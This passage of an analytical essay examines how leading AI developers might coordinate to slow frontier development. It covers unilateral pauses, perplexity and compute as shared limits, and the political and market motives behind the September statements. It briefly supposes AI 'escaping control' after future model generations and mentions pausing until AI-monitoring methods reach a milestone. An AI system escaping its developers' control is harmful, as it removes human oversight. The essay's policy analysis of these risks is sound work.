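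Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models remained before AI escaped control, waiting 14 days for each would gain 84 days. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. Others who share his position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". This strategy relies partly on publicity. A leading developer that stopped would send a signal that requires far more sacrifice than an essay, but it would fall behind if nobody followed.

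Amodei describes a different way to influence rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff can turn some safety measures into strategic complements. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

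OpenAI's September pause may have been the larger sacrifice, though it is harder to assess. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost", but they named no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If rivals learned of the pause only then, they could not have responded while it lasted. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause that rivals cannot see gives them no reason to pause.

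A pause in releases has a related drawback. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping a model internal also hides it from rivals, and the longer a developer can hide its progress, the more attractive it is to cheat on an agreement to slow down. A release pause without outside evaluators could therefore weaken such an agreement, even if both developers meant well.

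Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable delays. The evidence for these two companies so far is Hassabis's and Musk's posts and the companies' signatures on the White House accord.

### Finding a measure that rivals can agree on

Developers that wanted to slow down together would have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and says OpenAI will probably find it hard to get every leading developer to agree. Coordination also faces a legal obstacle that the models leave out. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult, whereas Altman has said OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption before it starts work on safety.

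On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and a lower score means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) presents the proposal as an answer to the question, open since September, of how to measure the pace of development. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This is a form of agreed trigger based on a level of capability rather than an accident.

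OpenAI also published its own scores, measured on internal code. Log perplexity had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began solving open mathematical problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as recognising that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Publishing the scores is therefore a more informative signal than an endorsement, because a developer interested only in winning would have kept them private. It could also lead developers who are behind to try harder if they discover that they are close.

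Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with two objections. First, each company measures its models on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. Second, a limit on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful outputs. Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The partial test ban of 1963 had a similar weakness, because testing could continue underground.

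Developers could also disclose their computing power and have it verified. Inspectors might find it easier to count chips and hours of use than to compare private test scores. But a member of METR quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same computing power. A developer could therefore stay within a compute limit and still advance quickly. Evaluators inside each company could run the same tests everywhere, which would address Kaplan's first objection. To address the second, they would have to test finished models as well as the results of pre-training.

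### Other reasons for the September statements

The speed of AI progress is the strongest alternative to the accident as an explanation for the calls for a slowdown. Amodei put it first among his reasons, and over a thousand employees had already asked for ways to control the pace on that basis alone. If AI was speeding up research at every leading company, each could have become alarmed by its own results at about the same time, without a public signal. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei also said that no safety or security incident had prompted Anthropic's postponement in November, which suggests that the accident had limited direct influence on that decision.

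The companies may also have had a political motive. Their statements came 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress wanted the House to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But Anthropic announced its most concrete measures on 30 November, almost four weeks after the election, when the companies would have had little reason to go further if the statements had been purely about the election.

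The timing is weaker evidence against an attempt to shape regulation, because the elections brought what Parekh calls a "blue wave", which may have made federal rules more likely. Amodei's positions count against the simplest version of that explanation, since he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. But a company could still favour strict rules if it expected to meet them more easily than its rivals. Whatever the motive, the threat of legislation may have changed the payoffs by making uncontrolled racing less attractive. That mechanism is different from changing what developers expect of each other.

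Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader has more to gain than a laggard from an agreement that preserves everyone's position, but Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind on Karpf's account, also endorsed the proposal. Stock listings explain the support for a slowdown even less, since Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November while OpenAI postponed its own and reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

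Share prices also give conflicting evidence on how much restraint costs. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the postponement and the waiting period. They had dipped below their issue price the week before. Investors may have thought the measures too small to matter, or other news may have moved the price.

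Developers saw the accident and the acceleration in AI research in the same summer, so the timing cannot separate their effects. A similar accident during a period of steady progress would allow a better comparison, but the closest available cases are the milder incidents that Amodei mentions at Anthropic and elsewhere. Those incidents do not seem to have produced public calls for a slowdown, but they also did less harm and attracted less attention, so they cannot show what effect OpenAI's accident would have had without the acceleration.
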